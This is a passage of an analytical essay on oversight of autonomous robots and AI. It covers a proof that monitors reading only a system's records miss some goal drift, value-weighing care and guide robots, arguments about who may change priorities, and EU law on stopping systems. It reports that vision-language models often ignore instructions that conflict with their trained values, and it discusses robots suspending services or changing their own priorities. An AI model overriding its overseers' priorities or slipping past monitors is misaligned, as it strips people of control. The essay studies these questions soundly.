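The informational argument is about cases where the machine's records lack the crucial facts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) states it formally. Its "record" is every input, internal state, output and log that a system can read, and "drift" is any departure from the goal set by the person or institution in charge. An "anchor" is a point where information or judgment from outside the record enters.

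In their Proposition 1, two runs leave identical records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one. Using a more sophisticated monitor, or adding more monitors that read the same record, would not fix this.

One of their examples is an entry in a paper's bibliography. The authors, title and journal may all look plausible, but nobody can tell from the paper alone whether the cited work exists. In another, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. If the alias points to service B, the agent may send the same commands and receive the same replies while it changes the wrong service. Carey described a similar failure in 2017. His robot checks its model by predicting what a human will choose,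 but it records two different actions as one. Its predictions look perfect, so it goes on to act alone and performs the worse action every time.

The delivery robot could also produce identical logs, with the same doors, times and chimes, on a night when the patients sleep through and a night when six of them lie awake. This example stretches the proposition a little, because the robot has not drifted from the timetable that the hospital approved. The nurse objects to the timetable itself. But the same proof works for any verdict that depends on facts outside the record, provided such a pair of cases can occur.

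The proposition applies only when that condition holds, and Li and colleagues accept that designers must show that it holds for each deployment. The proposition also rules out only a monitor that is always right. If the chime woke somebody on nine nights out of ten, a monitor that flagged every chime would usually be right, and that would probably be good enough for a hospital.

### How far apart the checks can be

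Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system in a certain broad class, whether it will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that simulates another program and switches goals if that program ever finishes. To predict the switch, an algorithm would have to predict whether an arbitrary program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always do that. The result applies to an unlimited future, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a robot will keep its goal for the next month. But it means testing before deployment can't always replace checks during operation.

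They offer a formula for how far apart those checks may be. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier steps were correct. Then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. The designer chooses a target τ for this probability, and the longest stretch allowed between checks is the largest whole number L for which p^L is at least τ, or ln τ / ln p rounded down.

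With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the formula gives 13.5, so the limit is 13 steps. The probability that all 13 are correct is about 0.51, and a fourteenth step would lower it to 0.49. The limit is very sensitive to both p and the target. If p is 0.99, the limit rises to 68 steps. If p stays at 0.95 but the target is 0.9, it falls to 2.

A target of 0.5 is lax, since it accepts almost an even chance that something has gone wrong before anyone looks. It makes sense only if the checks are very good. Li and colleagues calculate that if each check corrects at least 99 per cent of the errors that reach it, a task of 100 steps with eight checks has at most a 3.8 per cent chance that any check leaves an error in place. These figures are illustrative, and designers would have to measure the real ones in each deployment. A human checker may fall well short of 99 per cent, as the remote assistant's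 wrong answer in Austin suggests. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

The formula has a more basic limitation for value-based overrides, which is that it only schedules checks on whether a system is carrying out its goal. As p approaches 1, the permitted interval between checks grows without limit. If the hospital counts a delivery as correct whenever it arrives on time, its robot will score almost perfectly, and under the formula the hospital would hardly ever check it. Someone also has to review whether the goal is still worth pursuing, on a separately set date such as the expiry of Chicago's pilot.

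### Who or what can supply the missing information

Proposition 1 of *The Ineliminable Anchor* shows that some verdicts need information from outside a given record. Machines can often provide that information. A program can search the literature for the cited paper, an authenticated identifier can distinguish service A from service B, and a microphone on the ward can pick up voices after the chime. The proposition therefore does not establish the subtitle's claim that human judgment is a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI. Li and colleagues agree that data, sensors and software can all serve as anchors, and that designers can automate a check once they have validated it. They base the human requirement on a separate claim, that people or institutions must authorise the goals of any system meant to serve human purposes. That may well be right, but it concerns who is entitled to decide,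 which a theorem about records cannot prove.

A microphone only makes the record longer, and other facts will always remain outside it. The same limit applies to people. A night manager who relies on complaint forms will learn nothing about a patient who is too ill to fill one in, so two very different nights could leave him with the same evidence. The proof applies to any judge, whether a program or a person, who has only a fixed body of evidence.

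A system does not have to establish that its goal is wrong before it can act on the possibility. If the odds in the off-switch example were reversed, so that U was +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, acting would be worth −2, switching off would be worth zero, and deferring to a rational human would be worth 4. The robot's best move would be to ask, and to stop if nobody was there to answer. A delivery robot with a microphone and a rough estimate of the value of sleep could do the same at a hospital ward door at 2 a.m. It would then be suspending its own work because of the effect on people, without any fault having occurred. A supporter of the conceptual argument could accurately say that the robot was applying a standard that people gave it, but the suspension would be just as useful to the hospital.

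Harms that nobody anticipated are a harder problem. If the delivery robot's designers never thought of sleep, the robot in effect assigns sleep a value of zero, with no uncertainty, so it gains nothing by asking whether sleep matters. Carey argues that a system of this kind would accept correction reliably only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is computationally intractable.

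No single person can list everything that matters either. But people in a hospital have different concerns, and a patient who has been awake since two in the morning will complain even if no engineer thought of sleep as a variable. AI could narrow this gap. If asked what might go wrong with a chime at that hour, a current language model would probably include sleep in its answer. It would be less likely to have local information, such as that one ward had just filled with patients recovering from surgery, or that the porters had been quietly propping the doors open so that the chime wouldn't sound. For now, a hospital has good reason to give patients and staff a way to object that does not depend on the robot's own triggers.

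## Robots programmed to weigh values, and the question of authority

A hospital whose delivery robot keeps chiming until people complain may simply have bought a crude robot. Researchers have built robots that weigh values against each other, for example by giving up a patient's exercise session to protect her privacy, or by leaving one visitor to help another in greater need. This raises the question of why a robot could not also judge that its service burdens people too much and start a value-based override itself. Knowing what such robots do, and who decided how much each value should count, helps answer that question.

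### Rules with exceptions

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot for a rehabilitation centre whose patients have diabetes. The robot leads exercise sessions, brings meals and reads each patient's heart rate and glucose trends from a smartwatch. Its ethical rules follow a format that Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each rule has a default, which pairs a condition with an action, and may add "unless" clauses. The condition in an "unless" clause is called a defeater. When it holds, the robot replaces the earlier action with the one in that clause.

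Under the rule for exercise sessions, when the patient is not exercising, the robot by default waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to go on, perhaps after a rest or some water. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

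The software checks these clauses in order and stops at the first condition that does not hold, so it considers a physical problem only if the patient has fallen short of her repetitions and has already had encouragement. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient with a sore knee who had finished every repetition. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond proportionately and avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the rest of its program. The trade-off between a patient's progress and her comfort is defensible, but it is a human judgment, and a physiotherapist might have made a different one.

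The rules about privacy come closer to a value-based override. The robot normally closes the door for a patient who cares about privacy. If the room is at 26°C or above, it asks her permission to keep the door open. If she refuses, it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session. The robot gives up its task because it can't protect both her health and her privacy while doing it. It has not malfunctioned, and the heat alone would not have stopped the session, since she could have agreed to an open door.

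A separate layer of software monitors the robot's surroundings, works out which actions the rules require and sends them to the robot to replace whatever it had planned. In 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, this layer picked the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. The researchers used the same rules to work out the correct answers, so these results show that the software follows its rules but not whether the rules are good.

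The researchers wrote the nine rules and refined them in interviews with four academics, all of whom had published on this kind of rule. They did not interview patients or nurses. People can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its program, but the robot cannot revise them itself.

### Bargaining on behalf of two people

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) lets users set some of the priorities. In its example, a robot guides visitors around a shopping mall. It is taking Alice, who has a small child with her, to a bathroom she urgently needs when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Both have used an app to rank from 1 to 5 how much precedence the robot should give to people in various situations, whoever they are.

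| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People with an urgent need | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot negotiates on behalf of both users, taking each side in turn and adding one fact about that user in each round. It starts with Bob, because he interrupted, and presents his age. Alice's profile gives this 2 points, against 7 for her own child and urgent need, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. It then takes Alice's side and presents her child. Bob's profile gives this 5 points, against 4 for his own age, so the robot accepts on his behalf and continues to the bathroom. Alice goes first because of Bob's own priorities, and neither user learns the other's details.

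If the robot had mentioned Alice's urgent need before mentioning her child, that need would have scored only 3 points under Bob's profile. Bob would have had nothing left to offer, and the bargaining would have ended without agreement. In that case a built-in rule decides, such as first come, first served.

Reichert and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation. They invented 10 users, worked out by hand who should win in each of 90 cases, and found that the robot's choice matched their answer every time. As with the rehabilitation robot, this shows that the software does what its designers intended.

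Users have a real say here, but designers choose what users can rank and how the robot combines the ranks. The robot adds them up, so Alice's profile would put someone with an urgent need and crowd anxiety (3 + 3) ahead of someone with a health condition (5). Alice might well object, but she can change only the ranks, not how the robot combines them. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may build in their own beliefs without noticing, and recommend involving ethicists or user groups.

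### When the priorities come from training

Somebody wrote down the priorities for both of these robots. Many newer robots instead rely on vision-language models, which choose an action from an image and some text and acquire their priorities through training. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested which values such models favour and whether an instruction can change that.

The benchmark contains 8,707 invented household scenes, each with an image, some background and, on average, about seven possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could clean the slippery floor, which puts safety first, or try to comfort her.

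Language models wrote the scenes from details of real World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries. To label the actions, a model described how each person in the scene might react to each action. A model then inferred from these reactions which value each action prioritized, and another sorted the values into ten norms for household robots, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and following the owner's commands. Two of the researchers checked about a hundred samples at each stage. They agreed closely with the automated checks on the value labels, but less closely on whether a scene was acceptable overall. The labels therefore reflect language models' predictions of what people care about, which may differ from what a real household would say.

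Han and colleagues tested ten models that roboticists use, most of them small. They left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. They also left out a Gemini model made for robots, because running it on so many images was impractical. Much larger models might do better.

When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when that value matched their own preference, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when it conflicted. Random choice would have scored about 20 per cent, and only two of the ten models beat that by more than a percentage point in the conflicting cases.

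Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Even when a model could identify which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction less than 30 per cent of the time. Describing the desired value more specifically raised scores only modestly.

This is a problem for the people meant to be in charge of such robots. If a head nurse tells a robot to put sleep ahead of punctuality, she has made a value-based override. If the robot carries on as before, she has the right to change its priorities but no practical way to do so. Retraining worked much better than instructions, but a nurse can't retrain a model during a night shift. When Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on most of their scenes, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18 to 78 per cent.

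The benchmark does not measure whether a robot would notice a conflict that nobody had listed, or stop its service because of one, since a model can only pick from the actions it is given. It also does not measure whether a model's priorities are right. In the tests with instructions, a model scores well by following a value someone else chose.

### Four acts

"Weighing values" can refer to acts that differ greatly in how much they decide for other people. A robot can decline its next action, tell a person about a conflict between values, suspend the service for every patient, or change which value has priority from then on.

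| | Rehabilitation robot | Guide robot | Models in RobotValues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline its next action | Yes, when a rule requires it | Yes, it can put off one errand for another | Only by choosing another action on the list |
| Flag a conflict | Yes, to the patient or a nurse | No, it settles the conflict internally | Only if the list includes asking or telling someone |
| Suspend the whole service | No, only one patient's session | No | Not tested |
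| Change which value has priority | No, people replace the rules | No, users change their own ranks | Not tested, though most failed to switch when told to |
| Who set the priorities | The researchers, with advice from four academics | Users, from a list that designers wrote | Nobody explicitly |

The researchers programmed the rehabilitation robot to put exercise first until a patient is in difficulty, and then to put her comfort first. A defender of these robots might call this a change in priorities, but the robot is still following a rule fixed in advance. A robot that learns what people want, like the one in the off-switch game, goes further because it can revise its estimate of somebody's priorities. Still, even a perfect estimate of what Alice and Bob each want would not settle whose wishes should prevail.

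So far, these robots decline actions and sometimes flag conflicts. None has suspended a whole service or changed its own priorities, but only because people haven't built them to. A programmer could easily add a rule that suspended all exercise sessions if a third of the patients reported pain in the same week. A current language model could probably rewrite the nine rules and give sensible reasons for its changes. Anyone who thinks machines should not suspend services or change their own priorities therefore needs an argument that would hold even if machines did these things well.

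### The argument from authority

If patients disagree about how much exercise is worth giving up for privacy, and no measurement could settle the matter, whoever decides will impose one answer on people who would have chosen another. Those people can reasonably ask who gave the decision-maker the right to do that, and who will answer for it if it turns out badly. A robot has no mandate of its own, and nobody can discipline it, vote it out or make it pay damages. On this argument, a robot would lack the right to choose even if it always chose well.

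In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for government decisions. They propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. They argue that a person who can bear responsibility must take part in making these decisions, not just review the results afterwards. They contrast their view with that of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A sufficiently impressive machine might overcome his objection, but not theirs. They concede that machines can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect, but argue that these real gains don't settle who is accountable.

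They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as machines improve, because officials will find it harder to justify overruling a system that is usually right. Their example of lost oversight is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent out automated debt notices. Officials gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is good evidence that responsibility can get lost when people leave the process. It is weaker evidence against delegating to a system that works, because Robodebt itself was inaccurate.

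Few decisions about robots belong in this core. A police robot's use of force clearly would, but a linen delivery or a single choice between Alice and Bob would not. However, Engin and colleagues add that many small decisions can form a pattern that matters, as when social media companies moderate millions of posts. If guide robots across a country usually left disabled people until last, the injustice might not be visible in any single trip. For such patterns, they want continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct them, rather than a person present at every decision.

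Van Diggelen and colleagues divide the work in a similar way for the armed forces. People must make all the moral decisions, and machines may carry out those that people have already made. Because they count any decision that affects human values as a moral one, this would rule out much of what a care robot does, including encouraging a tired patient, unless somebody had decided on it beforehand. Somebody had done so for the rehabilitation robot, but quite possibly nobody had for a household robot that has to choose between attending to a wet floor and attending to a crying woman. On this account the household robot is more troubling, even if it chooses well.

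Van Diggelen and colleagues concede, though, that there is no sharp line between carrying out a decision and making one. The rehabilitation robot's rules vary in how much they leave open. One depends on whether a room has reached 26°C, which a thermometer can establish. Another lets a patient have a different meal, within her diet, if she is "particularly distressed", so the robot has to judge how much distress is enough. This matters little for a meal, but the same vagueness in a rule about restraining a patient would leave the robot to make much of the moral decision.

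### Stops that people authorise in advance

The argument from authority is compatible with programming a machine to stop for reasons of value. The hospital could decide that its delivery robot must end its night rounds whenever the chime wakes more than two patients. The robot would then suspend its own service even though it had not malfunctioned, and the hospital would be responsible for the suspension, as it is for the timetable. The same reasoning could support letting a machine trigger restrictions that an authority has approved in advance.

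Engin and colleagues reject the idea that a decision counts as human whenever people wrote the rules for it, because decisions in the non-delegable core are, by definition, ones that rules cannot capture beforehand. That may be right about the core, but it does not apply to the rule about the chime, which leaves the robot almost nothing to judge.

Engin and colleagues' demand that a person be present also seems stronger than their reasons for it. They describe an older arrangement in which a minister answered for every decision her department made, although she can have seen very few of them. If she could answer for a clerk's decision, it is not obvious why she could not answer for a machine's. They could reply that the clerk was answerable too, whereas the designers, buyers and overseers of a machine can all blame each other. That danger is real, but a hospital could reduce it by naming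 in advance the person who answers for the robot, without requiring her to be present whenever it operates.

The argument about using one AI system to oversee another is more persuasive. The second system may catch errors, but neither system can be held accountable for the outcome, so a person still has to be accountable for both.

Naming someone as responsible works only if she can foresee roughly what she is agreeing to. A manager who approves the rule about the chime knows that the linen will arrive late on some nights. If she instead lets the robot change its own priorities, she can't know whether it will come to favour sleep, speed or the hospital's electricity bill. She could accept the blame, but she would not really have made the decision. A mistaken stop is also usually easier to notice and undo than a mistaken change of priorities, which might affect every ward for months before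 anyone recognised the pattern.

### People who lack standing too

The argument from authority gives no reason to trust whoever controls a robot. Patients did not choose the researchers who wrote the rehabilitation robot's rules, and parents in Austin did not choose the managers who kept Waymo's cars running during the school run. Engin and colleagues also apply their standard to private companies, and conclude that companies cannot legitimately take over core governing functions, however capable they are.

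A stronger objection is that if neither the manager nor the machine has standing, the better judge of the two should decide, and that may be the machine. A patient might sensibly prefer a machine that reliably took her sleep into account to a manager who cared only about costs.

The objection is strong when those are the only candidates, but a hospital usually has others. It could give the decision to a committee that included patients and nurses. Replacing the manager with a machine would still leave people involved, because somebody would have to choose the machine and its instructions. That person would gain much of the manager's power while attracting less attention. A hospital can remove a bad machine or a bad manager, but the person who installed the machine might still be there to choose the next one.

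### When there is no time to ask

Waiting for a person to decide can also lead to deaths. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that some missiles arrive too fast for a person to operate the defences by hand, and that an enemy can cut a radio link. Requiring a human decision in such conditions may only provide someone to blame, since a person without enough time or information is not really in control. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

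For care robots, this is often enough. Under one of its rules, the rehabilitation robot gives a patient an approved snack and informs a nurse, without waiting for permission, if she asks for food between meals and her glucose is low. Reichert and colleagues' robot likewise suspends bargaining in certain emergencies.

An emergency that nobody foresaw is harder. Forbidding the robot to choose a response would amount to choosing whatever its software does by default, and even standing still might be the worst response. It seems better to let the robot act to prevent serious and immediate harm, then have a person review the action and decide what the robot should do next time. Engin and colleagues would probably object to this if the action was coercive or irreversible, and they have a good case when the robot might use force.

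Emergencies like this do little to support giving machines a general right to change priorities. When a nurse learns that the delivery robot is waking patients at 2 a.m., she can pause it immediately. The hospital then has until the following night to discuss how to weigh punctual deliveries against patients' sleep.

### What remains for people to decide

The argument from authority justifies reserving only some decisions for people. A robot may flag a conflict, and it may decline an action within limits that people set. Those limits are needed because refusing can also cause harm, for example if a robot that won't enter a ward is carrying antibiotics. A robot may also suspend a whole service, on terms set by people who have the authority to set them and who will answer for the result. But only people should change which value has priority, even if a robot would choose better, because the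 change commits others to a contested choice that nobody has yet agreed to answer for. An AI tool could still propose new priorities, provided that people were free to reject them.

*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) suggests how to divide this authority for a guide robot that works between a railway station and a shopping mall. The station draws up a short list of acceptable priorities, such as urgent needs first or strict queue order, and authorised staff select one for each shift. If they choose urgent needs, and a tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet, the robot helps the distressed person and tells the tourist why she has to wait. She can challenge that decision and ask for a member of staff, but can't change the robot's priorities.

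Unlike Reichert and colleagues, Ng does not let users set the robot's values, arguing that this would invite coercion and conflict and burden people who are short of time. That is a good reason not to let the tourist change the rule on the spot, but a weaker reason to stop users from entering rankings at home. Nobody has tested the design, and Ng accepts that some people will find it harder than others to make a challenge.

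The design also lets the organisation that runs the robot decide what goes on the list, which is the most important choice. The station might favour whichever priorities keep shoppers moving. The tourist can challenge her place in the queue but not the list itself. If she thought strict queue order was the only fair rule, she would have to persuade the station or find an authority that could overrule it.

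## How European Union law assigns the power to stop and change a system

European Union law lets regulators overrule an organisation that runs a robot, but only on certain grounds. It also puts duties on the organisation, the manufacturer and the people who watch the machine. The main law is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets benefits. Others are because they belong to a product, usually as a safety component, and another Union law requires an outside body to check that product before it goes on sale.

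Robots generally fall into the product group. In July 2026 the Union changed the rules for much of that group, so several of the Act's articles no longer apply directly to many robots. Those articles still give the fullest account in Union law of who may stop or change an automated system.

### Who acts under the AI Act

| Provision | Who acts | When | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
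| Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | At any time during use | Can decline to use it, disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop it |
| Article 26 | The deployer | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| Article 20 | The provider | It has reason to think that the system does not meet the Act's requirements | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
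| Article 79 | The national authority that checks products on the market | It finds that a system suspected of presenting a risk breaks the Act | Must order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 82 | The same authority | A high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk | Must order measures that remove the risk |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build the system so that an overseer can stop it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The article does not limit this to malfunctions, so she can also stop a system because she thinks its results are unfair. But it gives her only the practical means to override the system. The right to do so has to come from the deployer, which under Article 26 must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act otherwise leaves deployers free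 to organise their staff, so an employer could let an overseer reverse a single decision but leave the choice to end the service to management.

The deployer's duty to suspend comes close to a legal duty to make a value-based override, because it applies to a system that people are using as its makers instructed. Its weakness is that the deployer judges whether a risk exists and may lose money if it finds one. The Act also sets no test for resuming use, so presumably the deployer can resume when it believes the risk has gone, unless an authority has intervened.

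Providers have a narrower duty. They must correct or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's requirements, but if a system meets those requirements and still presents a risk, they need only investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. The provider then redesigns the system only if it chooses to or is ordered to under Article 82.

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, a company has at most 15 working days to comply once a national authority finds that its system breaks the Act. If the company fails to comply, the authority takes provisional measures itself and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measures count as justified and the other national authorities must restrict the system too. A finding in one country can therefore take a system off the market throughout the Union, whereas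 an order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles has no legal force in Texas.

"Recall" also has a broader meaning in the AI Act than it did for Waymo's cars, which stayed on the road while the company updated their software. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A European authority can therefore suspend a running service by ordering a recall.

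National authorities issue these orders because member states enforce the rules on AI systems, with EU-level support (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get documents about a system through the national authority, which must inform them and cooperate with them when it finds a risk to those rights. But the Act does not let these bodies order that a system be stopped. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act may complain to the authority, but a complaint does not oblige anyone to suspend the system.

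### Which objections count as a risk

Article 79 of the AI Act takes its definition of a product that presents a risk from an older Union law on checking goods. A product meets that definition if it could harm certain public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and normal use. The AI Act applies this test to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The authority therefore has to judge how much harm people should accept, which no measurement can settle. Austin's school district could have made its case against Waymo in nearly the same terms as this definition.

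The fundamental rights are those in the Union's Charter, including privacy, non-discrimination, fair working conditions and the rights of children and disabled people. A complaint that a delivery robot films passers-by or keeps blocking a wheelchair ramp would fit reasonably well. A complaint about lost sleep might also fit. In *Moreno Gómez v. Spain* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Spain had violated a woman's right to respect for her home and private life by failing to deal with night-time noise from the clubs around her flat. She had endured serious noise for years, however, and a complaint about a chime in a corridor would be much weaker.

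Other objections do not clearly fit into this law. The Glendale council member who thought that delivery robots were taking society in the wrong direction was not describing a risk to anyone's rights. New Yorkers who found a police robot creepy would also have struggled to identify a right at risk, although residents of public housing could have argued that the police were treating them unequally. Workers can invoke a right to information and consultation, but no Charter right entitles anyone to keep a task that a machine could take over.

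Some of this arises because the AI Act, like product-safety law for lifts and toys, works largely by making providers meet requirements before they sell a system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who find features of that approach hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights. One reason may be that a lift's safety varies little from building to building, while a robot that respects people's privacy in a warehouse can invade it in a maternity ward. Articles 26 and 79 partly make up for this because they apply after the system is in use.

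The Act leaves out objections to a machine's purpose, which is defensible because a regulator that could stop any robot whose goals it disliked would be deciding how a society should live without having been elected to do so. The Act leaves such choices to legislatures, employers and customers. Its weakness is that anyone else who objects to a machine's purpose has to present the objection as a matter of rights or safety, or drop it.

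### How the 2026 amendment changed the rules for robots

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to those that are high-risk as part of a product. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the bodies to enforce the duties. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

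Article 79 is in another chapter and has applied since August 2026. To use it, an authority must find that a system breaks a requirement already in force, so for now authorities can use it mainly against practices that the Act prohibits outright or against failures of transparency.

Systems on the market before the new dates, and later units of the same models, are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. If a customer asks for a redesign because a system burdens people, the provider might prefer not to make the change, since it could bring the whole model under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

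More importantly for robots, the Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act in which most of the Act does not apply directly. Articles 14, 20, 26, 79 and 82 therefore no longer govern an AI system that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Union's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The additions have to reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Robots should therefore still need a means of being stopped after the move. But the list does not include Article 26, so a factory or hospital that uses such a robot has no duty under the AI Act to suspend it when it threatens somebody's rights. Machinery law has its own rules for manufacturers and authorities, which partly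 serve the same purpose as Articles 20 and 79.

Manufacturers had complained, with some reason, that they would have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine. The Omnibus requires the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. The Commission could try to write safeguards for fundamental rights into the new requirements, but it has little room to do so, because the Omnibus calls them "health and safety requirements" and machinery law does not otherwise protect privacy or equality. People who work with robots seem to have lost part of the protection they were due to get under the 2024 Act.

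### What machinery law requires of autonomous machines

The European Union's machinery law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It protects the health and safety of people and, where relevant, animals, property and the environment. It covers port cranes and probably most pavement delivery robots, which are too slow to count as motor vehicles. It excludes cars, so a robotaxi would come under the Union's vehicle-approval law, just as Waymo's cars come under separate vehicle law in the United States. It also excludes machines specially designed for the police, but it would arguably still cover a general-purpose robot dog that a police force bought.

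An annex requires manufacturers to build a supervisory function, where relevant, into autonomous mobile machines that work without a permanent operator. It sends a remote supervisor information about the machine and an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous is happening. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area where it is working, directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive.

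The supervisor needs good information to do her job well, as the remote assistant's mistake in Austin showed. But the regulation deliberately lets her give only a few commands, because detailed orders from another building could create new dangers. She can't use the supervisory function to change the machine's task, and her role doesn't require her to ask whether the task is worth doing.

If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and the space where it is meant to move. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe, which amounts to a right to redesign it, but only for safety.

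The regulation bars member states from blocking a compliant machine for reasons that it covers, but not for other reasons. Member states may also make their own rules to protect people while machines are in use. A city that kept delivery robots off a narrow pavement because residents wanted the space would be acting for a reason outside the regulation. It would need a power under national law, and it might still breach other Union rules on trade.

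### Software that manages couriers

Union law goes further when software manages people instead of moving a machine. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as meal-delivery and ride-hailing services. Their software can assign jobs, rate workers and close their accounts. The directive answers several questions that the AI Act leaves open, although it is not about robots.

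The directive requires a platform to have enough people to oversee the effects of its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override a decision. It protects these people from dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing this work. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of important decisions.

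At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work for it, with their representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the necessary steps to prevent such decisions in future. The directive lists modifying the system or discontinuing its use as possible steps, so the platform has to consider both.

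The AI Act has a weaker counterpart to each of these. It requires that overseers have authority, but doesn't protect them from an employer who resents how they use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but doesn't have to involve them in evaluating it afterwards. Member states may adopt laws that are better for workers, and unions and employers may agree on better terms. A European dockworkers' union could therefore bargain for staffing rules like those on the American East Coast without conflicting with the AI Act.

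The directive's strength comes partly from its narrow subject. If a platform closes a courier's account by mistake, she loses her income that day, and it is clear who was harmed. It is much harder to identify everyone a pavement robot affects or to choose someone to represent them. The directive also protects couriers only against the software that manages them, so it would give them no right to object if a platform replaced them with robots.

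Unlike a regulation, a directive binds private companies only once it is written into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. An overseer who overrides an automated decision can rely on the protection against dismissal if her country has transposed the directive properly. If the country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. She may be able to claim damages from the state, and the Commission can take the state to court, but either would take far longer than most people can wait after losing a job.

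### Why overseers may not use their powers

All these laws rely on people to step in when they should. The EDPS argued in 2025 that this reliance often rests on mistaken assumptions, and warned that rules built on them can leave companies with unclear duties. Its paper offers no legal interpretation. It also does not treat robotics as a distinct subject, so its evidence comes mostly from software that advises or decides.

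Automated recommendations can influence human judgement. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used software to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the software. The EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system, organisations treat it as if it were deciding alone.

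Explanations do not reliably help overseers. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations made their choices less accurate. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers interpret a system's output and avoid relying on it too much. A plausible explanation might satisfy the first requirement and make the second harder to meet.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system, the agency to override it, and what the paper calls fitting intentions, meaning that she tries to protect the people affected. The AI Act covers the first two in some detail. It covers agency only by requiring that overseers have authority and support. No statute can guarantee fitting intentions, and an employer can undermine them by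 rewarding speed.

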